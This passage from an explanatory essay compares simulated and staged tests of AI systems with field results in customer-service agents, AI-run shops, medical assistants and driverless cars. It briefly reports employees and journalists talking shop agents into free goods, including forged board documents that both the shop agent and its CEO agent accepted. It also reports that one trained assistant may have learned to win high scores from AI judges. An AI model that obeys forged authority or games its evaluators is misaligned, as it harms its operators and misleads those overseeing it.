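| Switching to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. As the simulated customer, GPT-4o gave a name and postcode in a full sentence, the agent found the order, and they finished in three turns. The person's conversation took eight turns. They gave the same details as a fragment, ran into an authentication error, tried a username instead, and later couldn't identify the order.

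The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate people than with people themselves. Zhou and colleagues think these models were bad at following the detailed instructions for their roles. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent.

### Measuring how wrong a simulator is

An overall success rate can hide errors that cancel out. To catch these, Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five groups by difficulty, based on the agent's average success across all the simulators. They then calculated an outcome calibration error:

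ECE = Σ_b (|S_b| / N) × |p_sim(b) − p_human(b)|

Here |S_b| is the number of tasks in group b, and N is the total number of tasks. The agent's success rate on tasks in group b is p_sim(b) with simulated customers and p_human(b) with people.

Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. With simulated customers, an agent succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones. With people, it succeeds on 80% and 40%. The overall success rate is 60% in both cases, so comparing overall rates shows no error. The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10, because the simulated success rate is off by ten points in each group.

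Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested τ-bench's shop tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They found that simulated customers made the agent look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too weak on challenging ones. A company whose customers mostly bring difficult problems could therefore underestimate how well the agent would do. Changing the model that played the customer also moved the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points.

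In Zhou and colleagues' study, different groups of people doing the same tasks had a calibration error of 0.081 when compared with one another, so we shouldn't expect a simulator to do much better. The best simulator, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also had an error of 0.081, so it predicted the agent's results with people about as well as other people did. The worst, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had an error of 0.339.

The study's headline measure, the User-Sim Index, obscures that success because it averages six scores out of 100, only one of which is based on the calibration error. Four others compare how simulators and people communicate, share information, ask for clarification and react to errors, and the last compares their ratings of the agent. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3 despite its low calibration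 error, because it didn't write much like a person. The calibration error is a better guide than the full index for forecasting an agent's success rate, though the index is more useful for studying the conversations.

### Who decides whether the agent succeeded?

Simulated customers can also rate the agent after the conversation. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale and its overall performance by 18%. But it was slightly harsher than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

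People also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic score. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark marked as failures, and thought it had failed or only partly succeeded in a third of those marked as passes. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the automatic score misses much of what customers care about. That seems right, but customers' opinions can't replace the score, because a passenger may be happy with a refund that breaks the airline's rules, and the airline would still want to know about it.

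### Can better instructions fix the simulator?

Telling a simulated customer to be more difficult does not necessarily make it more realistic. In a test on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5 mini, as the customer, to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. It became less polite, which brought it closer to people, but it showed no more emotion than before. It also expressed uncertainty in 13% of its messages, compared with 7% before and 6% for people. Its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

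This was a small trial of one prompt, so a better prompt might work. A newer benchmark, *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), includes emotional behaviour in customer conversations across ten domains. Simulating emotional customers would make a test harder, but only a comparison with real people can show whether it makes the test more accurate.

### The people were acting too

The participants in Zhou and colleagues' study did not have real parcels to return or flights to catch. A real customer whose flight has been cancelled has more reason to get angry and may not know details that the participants could read in their instructions, both of which would make the agent's job harder. But a real customer also has more reason to check the agent's work and keep trying, whereas a paid participant may just want to finish. The agent's success rate with real customers could therefore be lower or higher than 63.6%.

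The study's quality control may also have removed some difficult customers. The researchers kept only the conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had played the role well and answered the survey responsibly. One researcher checked 51 of these judgments and found that GPT-5 had rejected 6 of the 40 good conversations. If the rejected conversations were messier than average, the study understates how different people are from simulators.

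The participants were all in the United States, and 89% spoke English as their main language. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulators were least reliable as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Zhou and colleagues also caution that their results may not extend to other settings, such as clinical settings where language models play patients.

Only GPT-5.2 talked to people, so the study can't show whether simulators rank different agents correctly. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. This would cost much less than repeating every test with people.

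### Training an assistant on simulated people

Developers also use simulated users to train assistants, so a simulator's faults can affect the product as well as its test score. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (May 2026), Suh, Raj and colleagues trained copies of one small model, changing only the simulator. One simulator was an ordinary language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same language model after further training on messages that people had sent to chatbots. AI judges scored each practice conversation, and the training rewarded higher scores.

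Then 283 people worked on writing tasks with two assistants side by side for at least five turns, choosing the better response each time. A win rate of 50% means they had no overall preference. The simulator scores below are out of 100:

| Assistant | Score with role-playing simulator | Score with simulator trained on real messages | Win rate against original, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
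| Original | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with simulator based on real messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

A developer who tested only with the role-playing simulator would have judged the two assistants equally good, both 20 points better than the original, but people clearly preferred only one of them to the original.

Suh and colleagues suggest testing assistants with simulators the assistants didn't train with, as a cheap substitute for testing with people. In their results, this test identified the better assistant. But it also scored the other assistant 12 points above the original, an improvement that people didn't notice or didn't value. Since training had rewarded the same kind of score, that assistant may partly have learned to get high scores from the judges.

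The people in this study tested only the simplest role-playing simulator. On an automated benchmark built from real requests, assistants trained with role-playing simulators that had varied personalities did better, but still did worse than the one trained with the simulator based on real messages. The study also used a small assistant and didn't test customer service. Training on real messages doesn't guarantee a good simulated customer. UserLM-8B was built with a similar method, and it sometimes stopped acting as the customer.

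### Real customers and an AI shopkeeper

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has run shopkeeping agents both in simulation and with real customers. In its Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. In 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic gave an agent called Claudius a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a small fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, which lasted about a month. Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. Andon Labs restocked the fridge and secretly played the wholesaler, so the test was still partly staged.

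The shop lost money. Employees talked Claudius into discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube, and it sold other metal cubes for less than it had paid, which caused its biggest single loss. But Claudius also made mistakes with customers who weren't trying to exploit it. One offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Polite simulated customers could have exposed those mistakes too.

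For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. It let Claudius see what each item had cost, told it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer, and added an AI "CEO" called Seymour Cash. Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (2025), says that the business expanded to New York and London and that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. After the CEO arrived, discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the CEO approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that the business made money despite the CEO.

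Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the better model, because the tools, procedures and customers' behavior also changed. Anthropic notes that its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which could have improved the shop's results even if Claudius had not become a better shopkeeper.

In November 2025, Anthropic let the Wall Street Journal's newsroom try both versions. Joanna Stern, who ran the machine there, describes the results in an article republished by To Vima. Nearly 70 journalists had access to the first version, which gave away almost everything, including a PlayStation 5, and ended more than $1,000 in the red. The second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and the CEO agent, refused discounts at first. Then a reporter forged documents saying that a company board had suspended the CEO's authority and all for-profit sales. Both agents accepted the documents,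 and everything became free again.

A setup much like the one that had been mostly profitable in Anthropic's offices collapsed within weeks with new customers. But these customers had been invited to break it and faced no consequences for fraud, so they were more like a red team than ordinary shoppers. Anthropic's employees weren't typical customers either. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven real machines by then, all in the offices of AI companies or companies close to the industry.

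### When the customers don't come

Models have continued to improve at running simulated shops. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* scores a model on its bank balance after a simulated year. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of about $15,500 over five runs. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, the newer version adds dishonest suppliers and delays, based partly on lessons from the real vending machines.

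Results from real businesses in 2026 were much worse. In April, Andon Labs gave an agent called Mona, then running on Google's Gemini, $21,000 to run a café in Stockholm. By mid-May, Mona had spent more than $16,000 and taken in $5,700 (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Some of the spending was for setup, but Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff and canned tomatoes that weren't in any dish. In November, the café still had fewer than ten purchases on most days (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*). On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

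Andon Labs then let three of the newest models start their own online businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five, with $1,000 per business and no human help. All 15 lost money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists a business that printed funeral programmes, which made two sales and lost $503, and a Christmas business that made four sales and lost $177.

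These agents lost money without anyone tricking them. A simulated vending machine comes with customers, but a new business has to find them, and an agent can be good at pricing and restocking without being able to do that. Still, 77 hours is too short to judge a new business, and many human founders would also have lost money. The ranking is also little evidence of business skill, since GPT-6.2 Astra came first with no sales and an average loss of $89 per business, a worse result than doing nothing.

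## Did medical AI perform in clinics as it did in studies?

When a medical AI does worse in a clinic than it did in a study, the usual causes are that patients leave out symptoms, doctors have no time to read the output, or the clinic's patients differ from those in the study. Hostility is rarely the cause, since patients have good reason to want the AI to succeed.

The clearest demonstration is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford trial with 1,298 people in Britain. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants read a scenario as if they were the patient. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used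 whatever they would normally use at home, for most an internet search or their own knowledge.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people with chatbots. It did better at naming conditions, with odds 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of roughly 45%. In a public summary, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off with an online search or their own judgement. That is fair for naming conditions, but the chatbots made no measurable difference to how well people decided what to do.

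### Where the right answer got lost

The models named a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations, down roughly 26 points from 94.9%. At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

To explain the earlier loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later. A doctor would have asked for the missing information. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that tests of medical AI skip this questioning because they give the model a case that somebody has already organized. It cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors could reach the eventual diagnosis in 66 cases from the referral letter and the patient's own account alone.

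The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

The later loss happened because participants could barely tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these suggestions were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

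The scoring may exaggerate the overall gap. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that gave a longer list had more chances to be right. But the control group filled in the same form as the chatbot users, so the difference in list length between models and participants can't explain why the chatbot users did worse than the control group.

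### Exam questions and simulated patients as forecasts

Bean and colleagues also checked whether medical exam questions would have predicted these results. They used 236 questions from MedQA about the same conditions. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark, but their scores on a scenario's questions were only weakly related to how well people handled that scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenario.

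They then replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, so the simulation reproduced about half of the drop from the models' accuracy when working alone. They chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, about the same as the models alone, so the simulation reproduced none of the drop on that task.

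The simulation also predicted poorly which scenarios people would find difficult. If it had predicted this perfectly, a scenario that was ten points easier for simulated patients would also have been ten points easier for people, a slope of 1. For courses of action, the slopes for the three models were between 0.20 and 0.33. For conditions, they were between −0.17 and −0.01, which means no relationship. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios per model, and a slope as high as 0.5 is still plausible for Command R+, but all of them are well below 1. Simulated patients also varied much less than people did. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action either every time or never.

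### Would newer models do better?

The participants in the Oxford trial were paid £2.25 each to play a role, and people with a real medical problem might do better or worse. The same limitation applies to the paid participants who played τ-bench's customers. The trial's scenarios also covered common conditions, and the results might differ for rare ones.

The models' age is a bigger limitation. The trial ran from August to October 2024, and all three models are now far behind the best available. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but think it's unclear whether people using those models would benefit.

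Evidence from newer models is mostly indirect. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on 171 questions with varying amounts of information about the patient. The models were told not to assume anything about the patient that they couldn't know, and to ask for clarification or describe what to look for instead. On average, 47.5% of the responses contained at least one error. This suggests that missing information remains a problem for models released after the Oxford trial. But no patients took part, and the models tested weren't the strongest of late 2026.

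A more direct follow-up would repeat the trial with current chatbots. Tundra Space's *Improving the Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* lists one such study, which planned to assign 525 people to ChatGPT, Gemini or sources without AI in the summer of 2026. Some would first get a three-minute lesson, which could show how much of the problem goes away when people learn what to tell a chatbot.

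### AMIE with real patients

Google's AMIE, a system built for medical conversations, matched or beat primary care doctors at diagnosis in studies where trained actors played the patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tried it with real patients at a large Boston clinic. One hundred patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment, while a doctor watched each chat live. Research staff then emailed the patient's doctor the transcript, which included AMIE's list of possible diagnoses.

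Eight weeks later, a panel worked out each patient's final diagnosis from their medical records. AMIE had put the right diagnosis first for 56% of the 98 patients who also attended their appointment, in its top three for 75%, and in its top seven for 90%. Doctors who compared AMIE's work with that of the patients' own doctors, without knowing which was which, found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how safe and appropriate the treatment plans were. They rated the human doctors' plans as more practical and better value for money.

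The main finding from the studies with actors seems to have held up, a much better outcome than in the Oxford trial. One likely reason is that AMIE prompts patients for missing information, then summarises their answers and invites corrections. The patients also didn't have to pick the right diagnosis from its list, because they were about to see a doctor.

But the comparison with doctors wasn't independent. The doctors could read AMIE's list before the appointment, and most of those who answered a survey had done so, which may have made their diagnoses more like AMIE's. Their access to the list may also have inflated AMIE's accuracy. For 52 of the 98 patients, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it often rested on the judgement of a doctor who might have read the list. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher for these patients than for the 46 with a confirming test. The comparison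 also put AMIE at a disadvantage, because the doctors could examine the patient and AMIE couldn't.

The patients were an easier group than the clinic's usual ones. They needed a laptop or desktop computer, English as their main language and a single complaint. The study excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health problems. The 98 patients account for about 7% of the 1,452 urgent visits the clinic scheduled during the study. More than half of all the visits were by people over 60, whereas about half of the participants were under 50. Reweighting by age, as in the Los Angeles and New York example, could correct for some of these differences, but not for the kinds of patient the study left out. Two patients had to leave the study mid-chat because one wanted to discuss a pregnancy and the other a mental health problem, neither of which was the reason on their booking. In ordinary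 use, AMIE would have had to deal with both patients.

None of the 100 chats met the criteria for the supervising doctor to stop it. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the rate of such stops at about 3%, which would still be a lot of patients in a busy health system. The supervisors spoke up three times, once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats.

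Several of the problems were unrelated to medical reasoning. Technical failures ended some chats early. Halfway through, AMIE became so slow that the researchers switched it to a smaller model, so the results come from two systems. Doctors said in 16 of the 60 surveys they completed that they hadn't had a chance to read the transcript. A study with actors wouldn't reveal this problem, because it doesn't take place in a busy clinic where a doctor might not open an email.

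The study had no group of patients who went without AMIE, so it can't show whether AMIE improved anyone's care. In February 2026, Schaekermann and Chen's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announced a larger study with the healthcare company Included Health that will compare AI with standard practice. Google has since launched that study.

### Advice to working clinicians

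Three studies in Africa tested AI that advises health workers rather than patients. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, uses a tool called AI Consult that checks a clinician's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki et al., 2026) reports a later randomised trial of an almost identical tool at 16 of the company's clinics, with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients. The tool ran on GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026). Experts reviewed 2,000 of the visits and rated the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans higher when clinicians had the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

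The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 329 patients to the AI group and only 24 to the control group. After adjusting for such differences, Agweyu and colleagues found that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial rules out a large harm or a large benefit across all patients, but not a modest benefit. Treatment rarely failed in either group, and a better plan for someone who would have recovered anyway improves the notes without changing the outcome, so even a useful tool could show little effect.

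Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised its most serious alert, and judged 92% of its advice to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in the rest. The experts considered the clinician's decision about how far to follow it justified in only 28.4% of cases. The tool would have scored very well on a test of the advice alone, but that test would not have shown how clinicians responded to the advice.

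*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) found that good ratings on paper can also be misleading. At two clinics in Nigeria, community health workers saw each patient and wrote a care plan, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A doctor at the clinic then saw and treated the same patient, and rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. Academic doctors also rated some of the plans from written notes alone.

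The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the feedback was helpful. The academic doctors preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. The feedback led health workers to drop malaria tests that would have come back negative, but also to add tests for urinary infections and anaemia that came back negative. It didn't significantly increase the number of cases they detected.

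Missing information explains only a small part of this. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms that the doctor had recorded, its advice improved, but the improvement closed only a small fraction of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctor's. The model's advice on tests and prescriptions was about as likely to move a plan away from the doctor's as towards it. The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought them closer to the doctor's plan. The Oxford participants, who had no medical training, also had trouble choosing the right suggestions from their chatbots.

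The Nigerian study was also partly staged. The health workers didn't treat anyone, and they said they would normally have referred 77% of the patients to a doctor. The tool might do better with the simpler cases that health workers usually handle themselves.

### Cameras, alarms and mammograms

Similar gaps appeared well before chatbots. Google had developed a system that detected diabetic eye disease in photographs about as well as specialists, and began using it in Thai clinics. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) reports that nurses often took the photographs in rooms they couldn't darken, and that the system rejected 21% of the 1,838 images as too poor to assess. Slow internet connections also delayed patients. The system's accuracy on good photographs didn't help patients whose photographs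 it rejected, and they might then have to travel to see a specialist.

Later results were much better. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The system caught 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening disease, while the specialists who checked the images caught 84.8%, and their false alarm rates were almost the same. So the early trouble in Thailand was a poor guide to what the system could do once clinics had learned to work with it.

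Epic, which sells patient-record software to hospitals, made a model that warned staff about patients who might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported a score of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reported a score of 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model would have raised alarms for 18% of hospital stays and still missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

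This was partly because the model used doctors' orders, such as antibiotic prescriptions, as evidence of sepsis. It could therefore score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis, which is no use as a warning. Epic overhauled the model in 2022, changing its definition of sepsis and advising hospitals to train it on their own patients. Kamran and colleagues (2024) later tested the original version in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. When they counted only predictions made before doctors suspected sepsis, the model did about as well as guessing.

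Doctors' performance also changes between studies and clinics, which matters because researchers often judge medical AI by comparing it with doctors. Gur and colleagues (2008) compared nine radiologists' readings of mammograms in a laboratory study with the same radiologists' readings in the clinic, and called the difference the "laboratory" effect. The radiologists performed better and differed less from one another in the clinic. An AI that only matches radiologists in a laboratory study might therefore perform worse than they do in the clinic.

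But the error can also go the other way. People look less hard for something they seldom find, so a study with an unrealistically high share of cancers can make radiologists look more reliable than they are. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped mammograms with known cancers into radiologists' normal work, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers there, but only 12% when they read the same cases in a laboratory set where half of the images showed cancer.

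### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial avoided this problem by testing AI within Sweden's ordinary screening programme. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and marked suspicious areas. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), this cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

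*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results, from more than 105,000 women. Interval cancers are cancers found between screenings, after a mammogram that seemed clear.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
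| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Ecancer reports a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but a difference this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The trial mainly tested whether AI made screening worse. The AI group's interval cancer rate could plausibly be up to 18% higher than the control group's, just within the 20% limit the researchers had set in advance.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers probably wouldn't have been diagnosed within two years without it. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and two years is too short to know how many.

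Even so, MASAI is strong evidence that AI can do well in routine care. In MASAI, AI helped radiologists find more cancers, as earlier observational studies had suggested it would. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where the AI only has to point out something in an image.

The Thai system also read images, so the type of task can't fully explain the difference. Sweden's programme already had the staff and equipment to produce usable mammograms, so the software didn't depend on a patient to describe the problem or a nurse to find a dark room. The software also changed how many radiologists read each image, so part of its effect didn't depend on anyone choosing to take its advice. MASAI used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately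 to highly experienced, so a programme with different equipment or less experienced radiologists might not get the same results.

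## Did tracks and simulations predict how driving systems behave on the road?

Staged and field results are easier to compare in driving than in medicine or customer service, because crashes leave records. Police write reports on them, insurers know which cars have which equipment, and US companies that run driverless cars must report crashes to the federal government.

### Emergency braking and the dummy pedestrian

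Automatic emergency braking warns a driver who is about to hit something and applies the brakes if necessary. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, rates the version that detects pedestrians by driving cars towards a dummy on a track. The dummy is an inert target that can't hesitate at the kerb or jump back. Until 2022, the rating tests took place only in daylight.

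IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) used nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes to compare identical vehicles with and without automatic emergency braking for pedestrians. Cars with the system had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes. The underlying study, Jessica Cicchino's *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk*, also compared pedestrian crashes with a type of crash that the system can't affect, to guard against a misleading result if people who buy the system also drive less.

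For about 650 of the crashes, Cicchino had details of the conditions:

| Condition | Odds of a pedestrian crash with the system |
|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% lower |
| Dawn, dusk or night, with street lighting | 33% lower |
| Night, no street lighting | no difference |
| Speed limit of 25 mph or less | 32% lower |
| Speed limit of 30–35 mph | 34% lower |
| Speed limit of 50 mph or more | no reduction |
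| Car turning | no reduction |

Pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB) helped in conditions like those on the track but did little in other conditions. This gap is serious because more than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night on unlit roads, according to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022).

The standard track test missed the systems' weakness in the dark because it was run in daylight, not because it used a dummy. Running the same test in the dark could have revealed the problem much earlier. When IIHS did so with eight small SUVs, scores generally fell from the top rating to the second with high beams, and to the lowest with low beams. The exception was a car that relied on radar alone, which did as well in full darkness as in daylight but had the worst daytime score of the eight.

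Track tests were less useful for predicting how many crashes the system would prevent. It prevented 27% of pedestrian crashes, far fewer than a buyer might expect after watching a car stop for the dummy repeatedly. Real crashes also happen on fast roads and during turns. IIHS didn't report whether cars with higher ratings hit fewer people than cars with lower ones, so these results can't show whether the ratings rank cars correctly.

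Ratings also influence what manufacturers build. In 2019, IIHS made a good daytime score for pedestrian autobrake a condition of its safety awards, and one in five of the vehicles it tested earned the top rating. Two years later, nearly half of the systems did. *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (IIHS, 2022) reports that when IIHS introduced night ratings, only 4 of the first 23 vehicles earned the top score, and more than half got the lowest score or no credit.

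Even the night test didn't cover different clothing, because its dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. For IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), researchers varied the clothes and drove three cars at an adult dummy at 25 mph. A Honda CR-V, which had earned the second-highest night rating, hit the dummy in 84% of runs, and a Mazda CX-5 hit it in 88%. Neither slowed at all when the dummy wore reflective strips like those on road workers' clothing. A Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every run but one.

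More light didn't always help either. With the dummy in white, the CR-V cut its speed by 95% under weak crosswalk lighting but only 62% under lighting twice as bright. A tester who tried only the brighter setting would have underestimated the car. Three cars are too few to show how common these faults are. The crash study didn't break down its results by clothing, so this work doesn't show how many road workers the problem has injured.

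### How developers test a driverless car

A driverless car has to handle a whole journey, whereas an emergency brake acts for only a second or two. Developers usually start on closed courses, where staff can step into the road or cut in front of the car on cue. They also write simulated scenarios, varying the speeds and positions of other road users, and replay recordings of earlier drives with new software in control. A recorded cyclist won't react if the new software brakes earlier than the old version did, unless the developers replace the recording with a model of how cyclists behave. Finally, they drive on public roads with a trained person ready to take over.

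Waymo, the Google sister company that runs the largest US driverless taxi service, combines several of these methods. It tests emergency reactions in thousands of simulated situations drawn from crash databases, studies of ordinary drivers and its own road tests. It also runs its software through billions of miles of virtual driving.

### Replaying fatal crashes

Waymo's most informative published forecast is a set of simulations in which its software replaced a driver in a real fatal crash. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues began with all 107 fatal crashes recorded in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. They excluded crashes with missing records, altered roads or speed limits above 45 mph, and did not use the software to replace motorcyclists, pedestrians, cyclists or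 heavy vehicles. That left 72 crashes, which produced 91 simulations because the software could replace either driver in some of them.

An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing who would use the results or why. If the original driver was speeding, software that obeyed the limit would reach the junction later and miss the other vehicle by luck. The researchers therefore started the software at a point from which it would have collided with the other vehicle if neither had reacted.

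In 52 simulations, the software replaced the driver whose unexpected action began the crash, and it avoided all 52 crashes. Many of these results are unsurprising, because the original driver had run a red light, drifted out of a lane or turned across traffic, and the software is designed not to do these things. In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond. It avoided 32 of those crashes (82%), made four less severe and left three unchanged. In all three, another vehicle hit the simulated car from behind. If these 39 crashes are a fair sample of similar ones, the plausible range for the avoidance rate is about 67% to 91%.

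Some modelling choices made the task harder than real driving. The other driver never braked or swerved, and the researchers ran each case five times and kept the worst result. Other choices may have made it easier. The simulated sensors performed at an average level, and most of the surrounding traffic was missing because police reports rarely describe it. Scanlon and colleagues warn that the software only narrowly avoided some of the crashes.

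The original drivers were also a low standard for comparison, since some may have been drunk or distracted. A follow-up, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, compared the software with a model of an attentive, sober driver in some of the same crashes. The model started from the same position and speed as the software, so the comparison covered only emergency reactions, not any benefit of driving more cautiously beforehand.

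The biggest limitation is that a file of human crashes contains only mistakes humans made, so it can't show how often the software would cause a crash that no human would, or how people would behave around a car with no driver. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge this, and Waymo uses other methods to look for such failures.

### Waymo's record on the road

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside an estimate for human drivers in the same areas:

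| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the plausible reduction ranges from about 85% to 99%. Waymo also leaves a crash out of this category if it can't get the police report in time, and one or two missing cases would noticeably change a count of three.

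The road record makes it possible to check the Chandler simulations by type of crash:

| Type of crash | Fatal crashes avoided in simulation | Reduction in injury crashes on the road |
|---|---|---|
| At an intersection | 53 of 57 (93%) | 96% |
| With a pedestrian | 16 of 16 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 4 of 4 | 86% |
| Single vehicle | 6 of 6 | 97% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 2 of 5 (40%) | 48% |

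The simulations correctly predicted that the software would do least to prevent front-to-rear crashes. Across these five types, the software avoided 92% of the simulated crashes, while the reduction on the road was 85%. Most of that gap arises because front-to-rear crashes are rare among fatal crashes but common among crashes that cause injuries. Reweighting the simulated results to match the mix of human drivers' injury crashes, as in the transport formula, gives a forecast of 84%.

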